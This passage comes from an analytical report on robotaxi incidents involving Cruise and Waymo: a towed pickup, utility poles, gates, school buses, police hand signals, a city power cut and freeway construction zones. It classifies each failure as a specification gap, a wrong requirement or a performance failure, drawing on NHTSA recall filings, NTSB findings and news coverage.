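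The law firm Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators on 3 October. Cruise played or tried to play the full video at those briefings, but connection problems interrupted it at three of them, and staff did not point out the dragging. The law firm found no proof that they had intended to mislead regulators, but it did not interview the regulators. Cruise also kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately, even when it knew this was false. Smith concludes that the company misled the public and at some point began doing so intentionally.

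Cruise was penalized for how it reported the incident, not for the design of the car. In 2024 it agreed to settlements of $112,500 with California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million with NHTSA. It also accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. That December, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business.

NHTSA had opened an investigation two weeks after the crash to assess whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries, and notes that the car took avoiding action each time. The agency closed the case in January 2025 because the recall addressed how the cars behaved after a collision and no Cruise system was still operating on public roads. It did not rule on whether the car should have slowed down when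 the Nissan hit the pedestrian.

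## Why did Waymo cars hit a towed pickup truck, a utility pole and gates?

Between December 2022 and December 2024, driverless cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, and chains and gates. Nobody was hurt. Waymo filed a recall for each of the three problems, covering 444, 672 and 1,212 vehicles.

The evidence is weaker than for the Uber and Cruise crashes because Waymo wrote the filings itself and no outside investigator appears to have published a reconstruction. All three filings list the cause of the defect only as "NR", for "not reported", but they describe the faults in enough detail to show that the three cases differ. The pickup crash is the most likely of the three to have involved a situation that engineers had not thought of, since Waymo already knew about the gates and utility poles are common on streets.

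### Two collisions with one pickup

On the morning of 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight along the centre left-turn lane, and the pickup stuck out into the lane to its right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left side. NHTSA's *Report 30270-7013* (2024), which contains Waymo's account of the crash, gives the time as 10:25 and the car's speed as 35 mph. The tow truck kept going, and at 10:27 a second Waymo car hit the same pickup at 23 mph, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-6878* (2023).

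A momentary sensor fault might explain one such crash, but it is unlikely to explain two cars making the same mistake within minutes of each other. According to both reports, the car was also inside its operational design domain (ODD).

Waymo describes the defect as a prediction error in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). The wheels on the towed pickup's rearmost axle were turned sharply to one side. This was presumably the front axle, since the pickup faced backwards. The pickup therefore stayed at an angle to the tow truck. Waymo calls this a "persistent orientation mismatch" in its blog post *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) and says it caused the wrong prediction.

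### Why software would expect the pickup to fall into line

Towed vehicles normally straighten out, and a short equation shows why. *Parking Assistance for Trailer-Truck Transport Vehicles Using Sensor Fusion and Motion Planning* (2026) uses the standard form:

dψₜ/dt = (v / L) · sin(ψ − ψₜ)

Here ψ is the heading of the tow truck, ψₜ the heading of the towed vehicle, v the speed, and L the distance from the hitch to the towed vehicle's axle. If the tow truck drives straight, ψ stays constant and ψₜ quickly turns towards it until the two are equal. With L at 4 metres and a starting angle of 20 degrees between the two headings, the angle falls to about 1 degree after 12 metres, which takes 0.8 seconds at 34 mph.

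The equation assumes that the trailing wheels point straight along the vehicle's body. If they are turned by an angle δ, the same geometry gives:

dψₜ/dt = (v / (L · cos δ)) · sin(ψ − ψₜ − δ)

Now the difference in heading settles at δ instead of zero. The wheels roll in the direction of travel while the body stays at an angle to it. If δ is 20 degrees, the trailing axle runs about 1.4 metres to one side of the tow truck's line, far enough to put part of a pickup in the next lane. Waymo has not published the actual angle, so these figures are only illustrative.

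Waymo has also not published how its software predicts the motion of towed vehicles. Some planning software contains the equation explicitly. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning in Dense Highway Traffic* (2023), for example, uses it to model an automated truck with a trailer. A network trained on recorded traffic would probably learn the pattern without being given the equation, because nearly every towed vehicle in the recordings would follow it. Either kind of predictor would have forecast that the pickup was about to swing left and clear the lane. A predictor that ignored the tow truck and treated the pickup as a vehicle reversing along its own axis would have forecast the same, because the pickup's tail pointed left.

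This explains the first wrong forecast better than it explains the collision. The pickup did not straighten out, which should have shown within a second or so that the forecast was wrong. Uber's software had a similar weakness in Tempe, where it kept predicting that Herzberg would travel up the left lane while she walked across it. Giving less weight to forecasts that had just failed might have helped in both cases.

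A commentary reproduced in the AI Incident Database argues that no human driver would have been confused, because everyone has seen a vehicle on tow. That seems right, and a driver would not have needed to understand towing to avoid the pickup, since it was already in part of the lane. Waymo's filing calls such combinations of vehicles "exceptionally rare". The essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* objects when companies use rarity to suggest that a failure doesn't matter, and calls for an operational response as well as an engineering one. Waymo's engineers began sending out a fix after nine days, but the second car hit the pickup too soon after the first for an operational response to have had much chance of preventing it.

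### A missing requirement for towed vehicles?

Waymo almost certainly had a testable requirement not to run into a vehicle ahead in clear weather, and both cars violated it. Judged against that requirement, the collisions were performance failures. Waymo's more detailed specifications may also have had a gap, if neither the requirements for prediction nor the instructions for collecting training data covered towed vehicles with turned wheels.

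The counterfactual test gives some support for a gap in the requirements. Waymo's account implies that the software detected the pickup, so a rule to keep clear of any vehicle partly in the lane, whatever its predicted path, could have prevented both collisions with the same sensors and networks. But following this rule everywhere would make a car brake unnecessarily for vehicles turning out of its lane, so Waymo would have needed a narrower rule, such as one for vehicles that repeatedly fail to move as predicted. The collisions were more likely a performance failure, though only Waymo's internal requirements could confirm this.

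The fix may also have been narrow. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024) lists a video from 13 May 2024, four months after the whole fleet had the new software, of a Waymo car repeatedly leaving its lane behind a towed tree. In a follow-up letter, *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asks how the system handles normally stationary objects that it detects as moving, such as a load on a trailer. The video suggests that other unusual towed objects still caused trouble, but it doesn't show that the fix failed, because a towed tree may pose a different problem from a crooked pickup.

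### Four conditions for hitting a pole

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in a Phoenix alley was pulling over to collect a passenger when it hit a wooden utility pole. The passenger later said she heard the crash while waiting, according to NBC Miami. NHTSA's *Report 30270-7794* (2024) gives the speed as 8 mph and records that a vehicle was towed. The towing is weak evidence of serious damage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of automated and human driving, notes that operators also recover their cars because of sensor calibration or company policy.

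In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no "hard road edge" between it and the driveable surface.
2. The perception software gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path, as it might be during a pullover.
4. Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

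A hard road edge is presumably a line on the map that the planner must not cross. Most utility poles stand behind a kerb, so the map keeps cars away from them even if the perception software misjudges them. This alley apparently had no such edge. A news story reposted on a forum under the heading *The update corrects an error in the software* describes poles at road level with only yellow striping around them.

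The filing doesn't define the damage score, but judging by its name, it is probably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. A Waymo patent application filed in October 2016 (inventors Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues) describes a similar idea. The software excludes vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, then classifies an object in the car's path as drivable if the car could pass over it without damage. If the object is drivable, the car keeps to its path. No public document links the patent application to the 2024 score, so the connection is an inference.

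Some judgement of this kind is necessary, as with the soft-debris rule in the mattress example. But it makes an error in the score dangerous, because a low score will let the planner drive into a pole that the sensors have clearly detected.

The last two conditions help explain how the fault could have gone unnoticed for so long. Waymo had driven more than 10 million driverless miles by February 2024, but road tests would rarely have exposed a bad score. A car driving down the middle of the alley would have passed the pole safely, and one pulling over beside a pole with a rubbish bin next to it might have avoided the pole only because of the bin.

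### The dispute over the map

Waymo fixed both the software and the map. Its recall filing describes the map work as ensuring that "the map meets Waymo specifications" by adding a hard road edge near poles. Recall filings rarely mention what the company had required. The wording implies that a specification called for an edge and the map lacked one, which would be a performance failure. This isn't certain, because the filing doesn't give the date of the specification. If engineers added the rule about poles after the crash, the original specification may have had a gap.

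Koopman argues that there was no mapping error, because the alley's surface was driveable apart from the poles. In his view, the new map edges only worked around the fault. He speculates that the software correctly recognised the pole but had a setting that marked utility poles as acceptable to hit. The filing does not confirm that the software recognised the object as a pole.

These positions are partly compatible. A map can describe the ground accurately and still not meet the company's specification for where to draw edges. Waymo's list of conditions also implies that correcting either the map or the score would have prevented the collision. But the score matters more for safety, so Koopman is right to treat the map changes as secondary. A map protects cars only from poles that somebody has recorded, and a utility company can put up a new one at any time.

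His suggestion that one setting affected every utility pole is less certain. If all poles received a low score, Waymo would have had little reason to list the score as a separate condition. Waymo's wording better fits a score that varied from pole to pole, although it may simply have listed every step that led to the crash.

How the pole got its low score affects the classification. If engineers had entered a low value for poles in a table, the car followed a wrong requirement. If a learned component estimated the score incorrectly, this was more likely a performance failure. Waymo may also have had no rule against driving into a permanent object with a low score. The remedy included an improved response to "pole or pole-like permanent objects", which could mean a new rule, a better score or both, so the score's role remains undetermined. All three explanations are possible even if Waymo's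 engineers had anticipated a pole in an alley.

### Chains and gates

NHTSA was already investigating Waymo when the car hit the pole. NHTSA's *PE24016 Open Resume* (2024), dated eight days earlier, cites 22 incidents, including 17 crashes, and mentions gates and chains. The agency later wrote that several collisions involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

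NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven collisions with chains and gates that the agency had cited between December 2022 and April 2024, and nine more that Waymo reported between February and December 2024. Waymo stated that its safety processes had previously identified these barriers as an area for improvement, and that software updates were in progress when the investigation began. By its own account, then, Waymo had foreseen this type of hazard, whether or not it had written a requirement for it.

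The filing attributes the collisions to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded to them. Individual crash reports suggest that the cause may have varied. In December 2022, a Waymo car slowed for a barrier arm in a Phoenix car park and then drove into it, according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-4363* (2022). The car had evidently detected something, so the fault was probably in its response. NHTSA's *Report 30270-6561* describes a car that brushed a closing automatic gate while leaving a high school at 19 mph, which suggests a problem with predicting the gate's movement. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-6838*, a car hit a hanging chain at 2 mph. Chains are thin and may be hard to detect, but the report doesn't establish whether the sensors missed this one.

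Besides avoiding contact with a gate or chain, a car should recognise that the entrance is closed. In its June 2024 letter, NHTSA counted gates and chains that control traffic on private property as traffic control devices, and asked how Waymo made sure that its cars were authorised to drive near gated properties. A car that detected a chain and waited behind it indefinitely would avoid a collision without recognising that the entrance was closed. Waymo may have had a sound requirement for avoiding obstacles but none for recognising closed entrances.

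Most of these collisions were probably performance failures, because a company working to reduce a class of collisions presumably has a standard its cars are not meeting. The public reports are too brief to classify each one.

### Collisions after the gate fix

The final update reached the whole fleet by 26 December 2024. Waymo claimed only that it had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting chains and gates. Reports to NHTSA describe at least seven more such collisions between April 2025 and June 2026, four with chains and three with gate arms.

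In NHTSA's *Report 30270-11297* (2025), a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a chain across a car park entrance at 5 mph, and the company learned of the damage only two months later. NHTSA's *Report 30270-11805* describes a similar collision in Austin at 8 mph. In NHTSA's *Report 30270-11467*, a car in Los Angeles stopped for a closed barrier arm and then drove into it, much as a Phoenix car had done in 2022.

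Two other cases involved gate arms that had lifted for the vehicle in front, one in Atlanta (NHTSA's *Report 30270-10561*) and one in Scottsdale (NHTSA's *Report 30270-15671*). Many gates let through one vehicle at a time, so the arm may come down as a second car follows. If Waymo had no rule for this, these cases would be more convincing examples of a specification gap than the chains.

These later collisions don't show that the fix failed, because Waymo was driving far more miles by then. It passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week later that year, according to NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume*. A fair comparison would need counts of how often its cars encountered gates and chains before and after the update, which Waymo has not published.

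### Comparing the three remedies

| | Towed pickup | Utility pole | Chains and gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions described in the filing | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| First of these | 11 December 2023 | 21 May 2024 | 4 December 2022 |
| Start of the software release containing the remedy | 20 December 2023 | 29 May 2024 | 7 November 2024 |
| Whole fleet updated | 12 January 2024 | 6 June 2024 | 26 December 2024 |
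| Recall filed | 16 February 2024 | 10 June 2024 | 12 May 2025 |
| What changed | Software | Software and map | Software |

Waymo took about a week to begin releasing software for the pickup and the pole, but the final gate update came 23 months after the first collision that NHTSA cited, although Waymo made smaller improvements for gates in the meantime. This class of hazard took the longest to fix even though the company had already identified it. The first two recalls each concerned a narrow set of conditions, whereas gates and chains vary in shape, visibility and movement, and no single software change is likely to cover them all.

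The pole remedy is also the only one with two separate protections. The map can keep a car away from a recorded pole that the software misjudges, and the improved software can protect against poles missing from the map. For the pickup and the gates, Waymo mentions only new software and does not say whether engineers added a rule, changed a threshold or retrained a network. The remedy test therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a requirement was missing in those cases.

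A recall report can explain a failure in more detail. In a later filing on school buses, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described how its software reached the wrong decision. In June 2024, NHTSA asked Waymo for the causal factors and failure mechanisms behind the gate and pole collisions, and told the company how to request confidentiality for its answers.

NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025 without further action, citing the pole and gate recalls and its own data analysis (The Star, *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*, 2025). By then the agency had found 367 reports, of which 109 involved crashes and one involved an injury (CarComplaints, *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*).

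## Why do robotaxis go wrong around emergency scenes, police and school buses?

Traffic law lets some people and vehicles change the rules on the spot. A police officer at a junction can wave drivers through a red light or hold them at a green one. A fire engine on a call may use the wrong side of the road, and other drivers have to get out of its way. When a school bus puts out its stop arm, traffic has to wait, usually in both directions on an undivided road. A robotaxi that keeps following the ordinary rules in these situations may do the wrong thing. Its engineers therefore have to specify which instruction takes priority when several apply, and when an instruction ends.

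In the two best-documented cases, a city-wide power cut and a series of illegal school-bus passings, Waymo already had a rule for the situation. The failures came from how each rule interacted with other parts of the system.

### Driverless cars in firefighters' way

San Francisco's fire department began logging complaints about driverless cars in 2022, and by August 2023 it had recorded about 55 incidents that year. Cars drove into emergency scenes, stopped in front of fire engines or came close to running over hoses. The log doesn't give a rate, because firefighters reported what they happened to notice and there appears to have been no similar log for human drivers.

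Many of these cars had stopped, unlike the Teslas that hit parked fire trucks. Stopping is usually the right response when a driverless car's software can't interpret a scene, because a stationary car rarely hurts anybody. But a car stopped in front of a fire engine can delay help for people several streets away. The usual definition of a minimal risk condition concerns the risk of a crash, so it leaves out the harm caused by such delays.

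On 17 August 2023, a Cruise car carrying a passenger entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine on an emergency call. The engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light. Cruise said its software had recognised the engine almost as soon as it came into view, but buildings had hidden it until late and its position in the oncoming lane had made its path hard to predict. If this is accurate, the problem resembles the one in Phoenix, where Waymo's software wrongly predicted how the towed pickup would move. California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet after the crash.

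Similar problems have continued with Waymo. On 2 March 2026, one of its cars blocked an ambulance on the way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news digest that credits Axios for the story, describes a video in which the car is making a U-turn as the ambulance arrives. The car then kept starting and stopping while bystanders shouted at it. A police officer eventually spoke to Waymo through the car's speakers and told the company to move it to a parking garage. Emergency officials said the delay had not affected any patient.

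The same digest, crediting TechCrunch, describes a Waymo car that became stranded at a grass fire on Interstate 280 in August 2025, while highway patrol officers were sending traffic back the way it had come. To follow them, the car had to drive the wrong way on the freeway, which any sensible requirement forbids in ordinary traffic. Neither account shows what Waymo had specified for such a scene, so the cause of both incidents remains undetermined.

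### The power cut of December 2025

Waymo had a rule for traffic signals that have lost power, a situation one might expect its specification to miss. In January 2026, the company told California's Public Utilities Commission that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop (Waymo, 2026). In some cases, a car first requests confirmation from remote assistance that it may proceed, and it waits at the junction until someone answers.

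On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Some traffic signals were dark by noon, and for several hours Waymo's cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 pm, the cars started sending remote staff far more requests for confirmation than usual. Staff took longer to answer, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

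A modest shortage of staff can cause long waits. Suppose ten remote workers each spend 30 seconds on a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. (These figures are invented, since Waymo has not published the real ones.) If 25 requests arrive each minute, a quarter more than the workers can answer, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes.

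Waymo counted 829 cars that operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the commission's definition of a stop that needs outside help. Waymo cautions that ordinary congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour caused some of these stops, and that nobody can tell whether help was necessary without reviewing each one. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, so staff had to retrieve a car at most 63 times. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand.

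Waiting for confirmation is a cautious rule that usually does little harm when one car meets one dark signal. It works badly when a single event makes hundreds of cars request confirmation from the same staff. Waymo seems to have lacked a requirement for the fleet as a whole, such as a limit on how many cars may wait for an answer before the company changes the procedure. The delays during the power cut would then come from a specification gap, although not the one an observer at the junction would have suspected. If Waymo did have a required response time for remote staff, the delays were a performance failure.

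The remedies are weak evidence of a gap in Waymo's requirements. Waymo added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars need to make fewer requests. It called the event "a novel challenge" and told the commission that it raised no safety or reliability issue requiring new rules. Few cities had experienced a large power cut with hundreds of driverless cars on the streets, although large power cuts themselves are not new.

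### A bus that seemed to be blocked

Waymo's school bus recall (25E084), which covered 3,067 vehicles, is the clearest example of conflicting requirements in the public documents. The report NHTSA published explains the decision that led to the violations.

Waymo's cars were supposed to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and to stay stopped. They also had features to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which Waymo defined to include public and school buses. The two requirements seldom clash. Other vehicles should make room for a bus that is pulling out from the kerb but stay still while a bus is loading children. To tell these situations apart, the software has to predict what the bus is about to do.

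A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. The software then sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and it drove the car past the bus to clear the path while the stop arm was still out. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* quotes a transport official at the Austin school district who said that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign. A driver may leave a stop sign once the way is clear, but must wait for a school bus until its signals end.

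| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeds |
| 25 September to 14 November | Waymo receives 12 citations that it links to the defect |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves a hotfix outside the normal release schedule |
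| 5 to 17 November | The hotfix reaches the fleet in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while looking into a rise in the number of buses its cars were passing. Waymo finished updating the whole fleet eight weeks after the first known case. It reported no collisions, and said the system for detecting and avoiding people still worked fully while a car drove past a bus. This reduces the danger, but Austin ISD, the city's school district, reported that a car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

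### Conflict or bad prediction?

The case doesn't perfectly fit the definition of a requirements conflict. A bus with its stop arm out is not trying to leave, so the requirement to make way for it should not have applied. Better prediction would have prevented the wrong decision, so this was partly a performance failure, probably in a learned component.

It is still reasonable to call this a conflict between requirements. Waymo's remedy reordered the two requirements, so the software no longer ranks making way for another vehicle above staying stopped for a school bus. This protects children even when the prediction is wrong. Two requirements can also conflict when every prediction is right, for example if an ambulance comes up behind a car that is waiting for a school bus and has no room to pull over.

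The report describes both the faulty decision and the remedy, and the two descriptions match. This makes the remedy better evidence of the cause here than in most recalls, although Waymo wrote both descriptions.

The features for priority vehicles had existed before August without causing this behaviour, so the conflict had been in the software for some time before a change to another part of the system exposed it. Tests of either requirement alone could have missed it. Testing how the August release responded to a loading school bus might have revealed it, but the recall report doesn't say whether Waymo did this before deploying it.

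### Passings after the fix

The defect behind the recall may not explain all the violations in Austin. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that cameras filmed Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses 19 times between 19 August and 14 November 2025. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the defect. If all 19 violations led to citations, at least seven had another cause.

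Five of the 19 passings are poor evidence about whether Waymo's software fix worked, though critics often cite them as proof that it failed. They happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place, but the hotfix had only begun to reach the fleet that day. The last of the five happened by 14 November, three days before Waymo finished the rollout, so some or all of those cars may still have been running the old software. The five passings do show that Waymo reassured the district too early.

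Later cases are better evidence. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* reports that a Waymo car passed a school bus on 1 December, two weeks after the company finished updating its cars. The district and Waymo then held a joint test with seven buses, after which the district recorded another two or three violations, according to School Transportation News. Education Week (2026) counts 23 violations in total by 23 January, when the NTSB opened its own investigation.

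In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). If NHTSA counted all 19 of Austin's early cases, it must have found at least 20 later ones. But NHTSA lists only eight citations from the Austin district in its summary and keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

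The later passings may mean that the remedy didn't work, or that the cars were passing buses for several reasons and the recall removed only one. An earlier case in Atlanta supports the second explanation. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. Waymo said, in NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from there. This would explain the incident without any conflict over priority vehicles. A human driver could have inferred from the children that the bus was unloading, but it is not public whether Waymo required its software to make that inference.

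The district and Waymo also disagreed about what to do while the cause remained uncertain. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools while children were boarding and leaving buses, which would have narrowed the operational design domain instead of relying on the software to improve. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had done so or planned to. Waymo declined to suspend service. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its updated cars performed better than human drivers around school buses.

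Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally too. Austin's school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passings a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000 before the district began working with a camera company. The district calculated that Waymo's cars committed 1.5 violations a week, which would come to 54 in a 36-week school year, or less than 1% of the total. But Waymo's cars were a small share of Austin's traffic. A fair comparison would require the number of stopped school buses each group encountered. NHTSA asked Waymo for its number in December 2025.

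### The wrong answer from Michigan

The school bus passing that the NTSB has described in most detail had little to do with the recalled defect. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it.

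The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Four human drivers had passed the bus while the Waymo car was waiting, and a fifth followed the Waymo car past it.

The car behaved soundly by stopping and querying the agent when its software was uncertain. The agent answered incorrectly, and if Waymo required agents to identify active signals correctly, this was a human performance failure. The NTSB has not said what the agent could see, how long the answer took or what instructions Waymo had given. It has not yet determined the probable cause.

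The rule that let one answer release the car may also have been wrong. Suppose the software is 90% sure that a bus is loading, and agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the bus is loading is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

A 16% chance is far too high for a car that is about to drive past children. The real figures are unknown, but the calculation shows why a "No" should count for less when the software already has strong evidence of a loading bus. If the software had been only 50% sure, the same answer would have brought the probability down to 2%. Waymo could require a second opinion when the evidence is strong, but this would send more requests to remote staff, who were in short supply during the power cut.

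In a letter of 3 December, before the incident, NHTSA told Waymo to describe the criteria that either the software or remote assistance could use to decide that a car may pass a stopped school bus.

### Losing sight of the officer

Police officers give instructions that are even less standardised than a bus's lights. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes the rolling roadblock, in which a California Highway Patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes with its lights on to hold traffic back. Hogan didn't know what it meant the first time, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car. A Waymo car tried to get past a rolling roadblock in one of the incidents that preceded California's ban on Waymo's freeway trips in November 2026.

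That month, Waymo also filed a recall over how its cars behave at junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. According to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), the recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, because they could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals. The recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was following an officer's directions when something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

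These accounts suggest that the car stopped correctly and then started again too soon, as Waymo's cars had done at school buses. A simple rule to stay stopped only while the software detects the officer's stop signal would produce this behaviour. If a van passes between the car and the officer, the software no longer detects the signal, and the car may go back to following the traffic light. A safer rule is to stay stopped until the officer gives a new signal, even if the software no longer detects the officer.

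The safer rule has a drawback too, because the car could wait indefinitely and block the junction if the officer leaves or waves it on while out of view. The car would need another way to establish that the instruction had ended, such as a time limit or a call to remote assistance. Hogan also asks whether a car should obey somebody who waves it through a red light but isn't a police officer.

The public accounts don't show which rule Waymo's software followed before the update. If the engineers never specified how long a hand signal stays in effect, the collision came from a specification gap. If they programmed the software to obey only signals it could currently detect, the requirement was wrong. If they required the car to wait for a new signal, but the software lost track of the officer and the car moved anyway, the collision was a performance failure.

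## Why do robotaxis drive into construction zones and flooded roads?

Road crews, like police officers, can change the rules of a road, but they usually do it with cones and signs. In 2026 Waymo reported 24 events in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones, and one in which a car drove into floodwater that its software had detected. Waymo filed three recalls, and California banned the company's driverless cars from freeways.

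Roadworks and floods are obvious driving hazards, so Waymo's engineers probably did not overlook them. In the flood case, the requirement appears to have been wrong rather than missing. The freeway cases are harder to classify because Waymo gave two possible causes and did not choose between them.

### Why a closed lane is hard to recognise

A robotaxi's software uses a map to locate lanes, even when rain or a truck hides the markings. At a lane closure, the map still shows an open lane, and only temporary objects such as cones mark the closure. The software can't treat every cone as a sign of a closure, because crews also leave cones on shoulders and carry them on trucks, and braking hard for those cones on a freeway is dangerous.

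Cones also leave wide gaps. Federal work zone guidance recommends that the spacing between cones along a closed lane, in feet, be no more than twice the speed limit in miles per hour. On a 65 mph freeway that is 130 feet (40 metres), or about eight car lengths. A human driver sees the row of cones as a line and knows not to cross it. Software that treats each cone only as an obstacle will find a large opening with an empty lane behind it, and the car can drive through without breaking any collision requirement. To stay out, the software has to infer the line from separate cones and conclude that the empty lane is closed. The layout differs from site to site, and crews may change it overnight.

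Even software that recognises the closure needs a rule, or a trained component, that ranks it against other hazards. Vehicles leaving the closed lane merge into the next one, often while braking, so the planner may have to choose between a slowing truck ahead and an empty lane behind the cones. Engineers can't forbid the empty lane absolutely, because swerving into it is sometimes the safest way to avoid a crash.

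In an early case from August 2023, a driverless Cruise car drove into roadworks on a San Francisco street and got stuck in wet concrete. Fresh concrete is flat and grey, like a road, so the cones and workers around a site are a better warning than the surface. No public reconstruction of the incident appears to exist, so the cause remains undetermined.

### Thirteen events in April and May 2026

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs and that the construction zones were "pre-planned". Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced "operational mitigations", which included better awareness of closures. Koopman, in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, takes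 these mitigations to mean measures such as keeping cars out of construction zones already on the map.

On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo does not describe these closures as pre-planned, so a list of known construction zones might not have included them. Elliot Slade, a passenger, said the car "started freaking out" as it approached where the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026).

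Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June. It covered 3,871 vehicles, all with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system and able to make driverless freeway trips. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports that nobody was hurt in the 13 events and no car hit anything.

### Two causes joined by "and/or"

For the Phoenix events, Waymo mentions only the failure to recognise the signs. It attributes the Bay Area events to the software "inappropriately prioritizing" the need to avoid other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

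These two causes are classified differently. If the software recognised the closure but ranked another hazard above it, the ranking was at fault. That would be a wrong requirement if engineers had written the ranking, or a requirements conflict if they had required the car both to avoid hazards and to stay out of closed lanes without a correct rule for which came first. If the software never recognised the construction zone, that would be a performance failure, provided that Waymo had a sound requirement to recognise such zones. The phrase "and/or" also allows for different causes in different cars, or both in the same car.

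Both causes can easily occur together in a planner that weighs risks. Suppose the software assigns a probability p that a lane is closed and a penalty C for entering a closed lane. The car enters if the expected penalty, p × C, is lower than the penalty H for staying in its lane behind some other hazard. With invented values of p = 0.3, C = 100 and H = 40, the expected penalty is 30, so the car drives between the cones. Better recognition could raise p to 0.9 and the expected penalty to 90, which would keep the car out. Doubling C and leaving p at 0.3 would raise the expected penalty to 60, which would also keep it out. The counterfactual test would then support either cause, and an engineer could honestly report both.

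Koopman asks whether these fixes are hard to make work because of a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which a single network does the driving. If a network produced the ranking, engineers may never have written it down as a rule. "Inappropriately prioritizing" would then describe a learned component's behavior, and the Bay Area events could be performance failures under either cause. Waymo's filing doesn't show whether engineers wrote the ranking or a network learned it.

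Some news reports left out the uncertainty about the cause. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* attributes the incidents in both states to a failure to recognise closures and construction zones, while Transport Topics, relying on the same recall, attributes the Bay Area events to wrong priorities.

### What the June remedy changed

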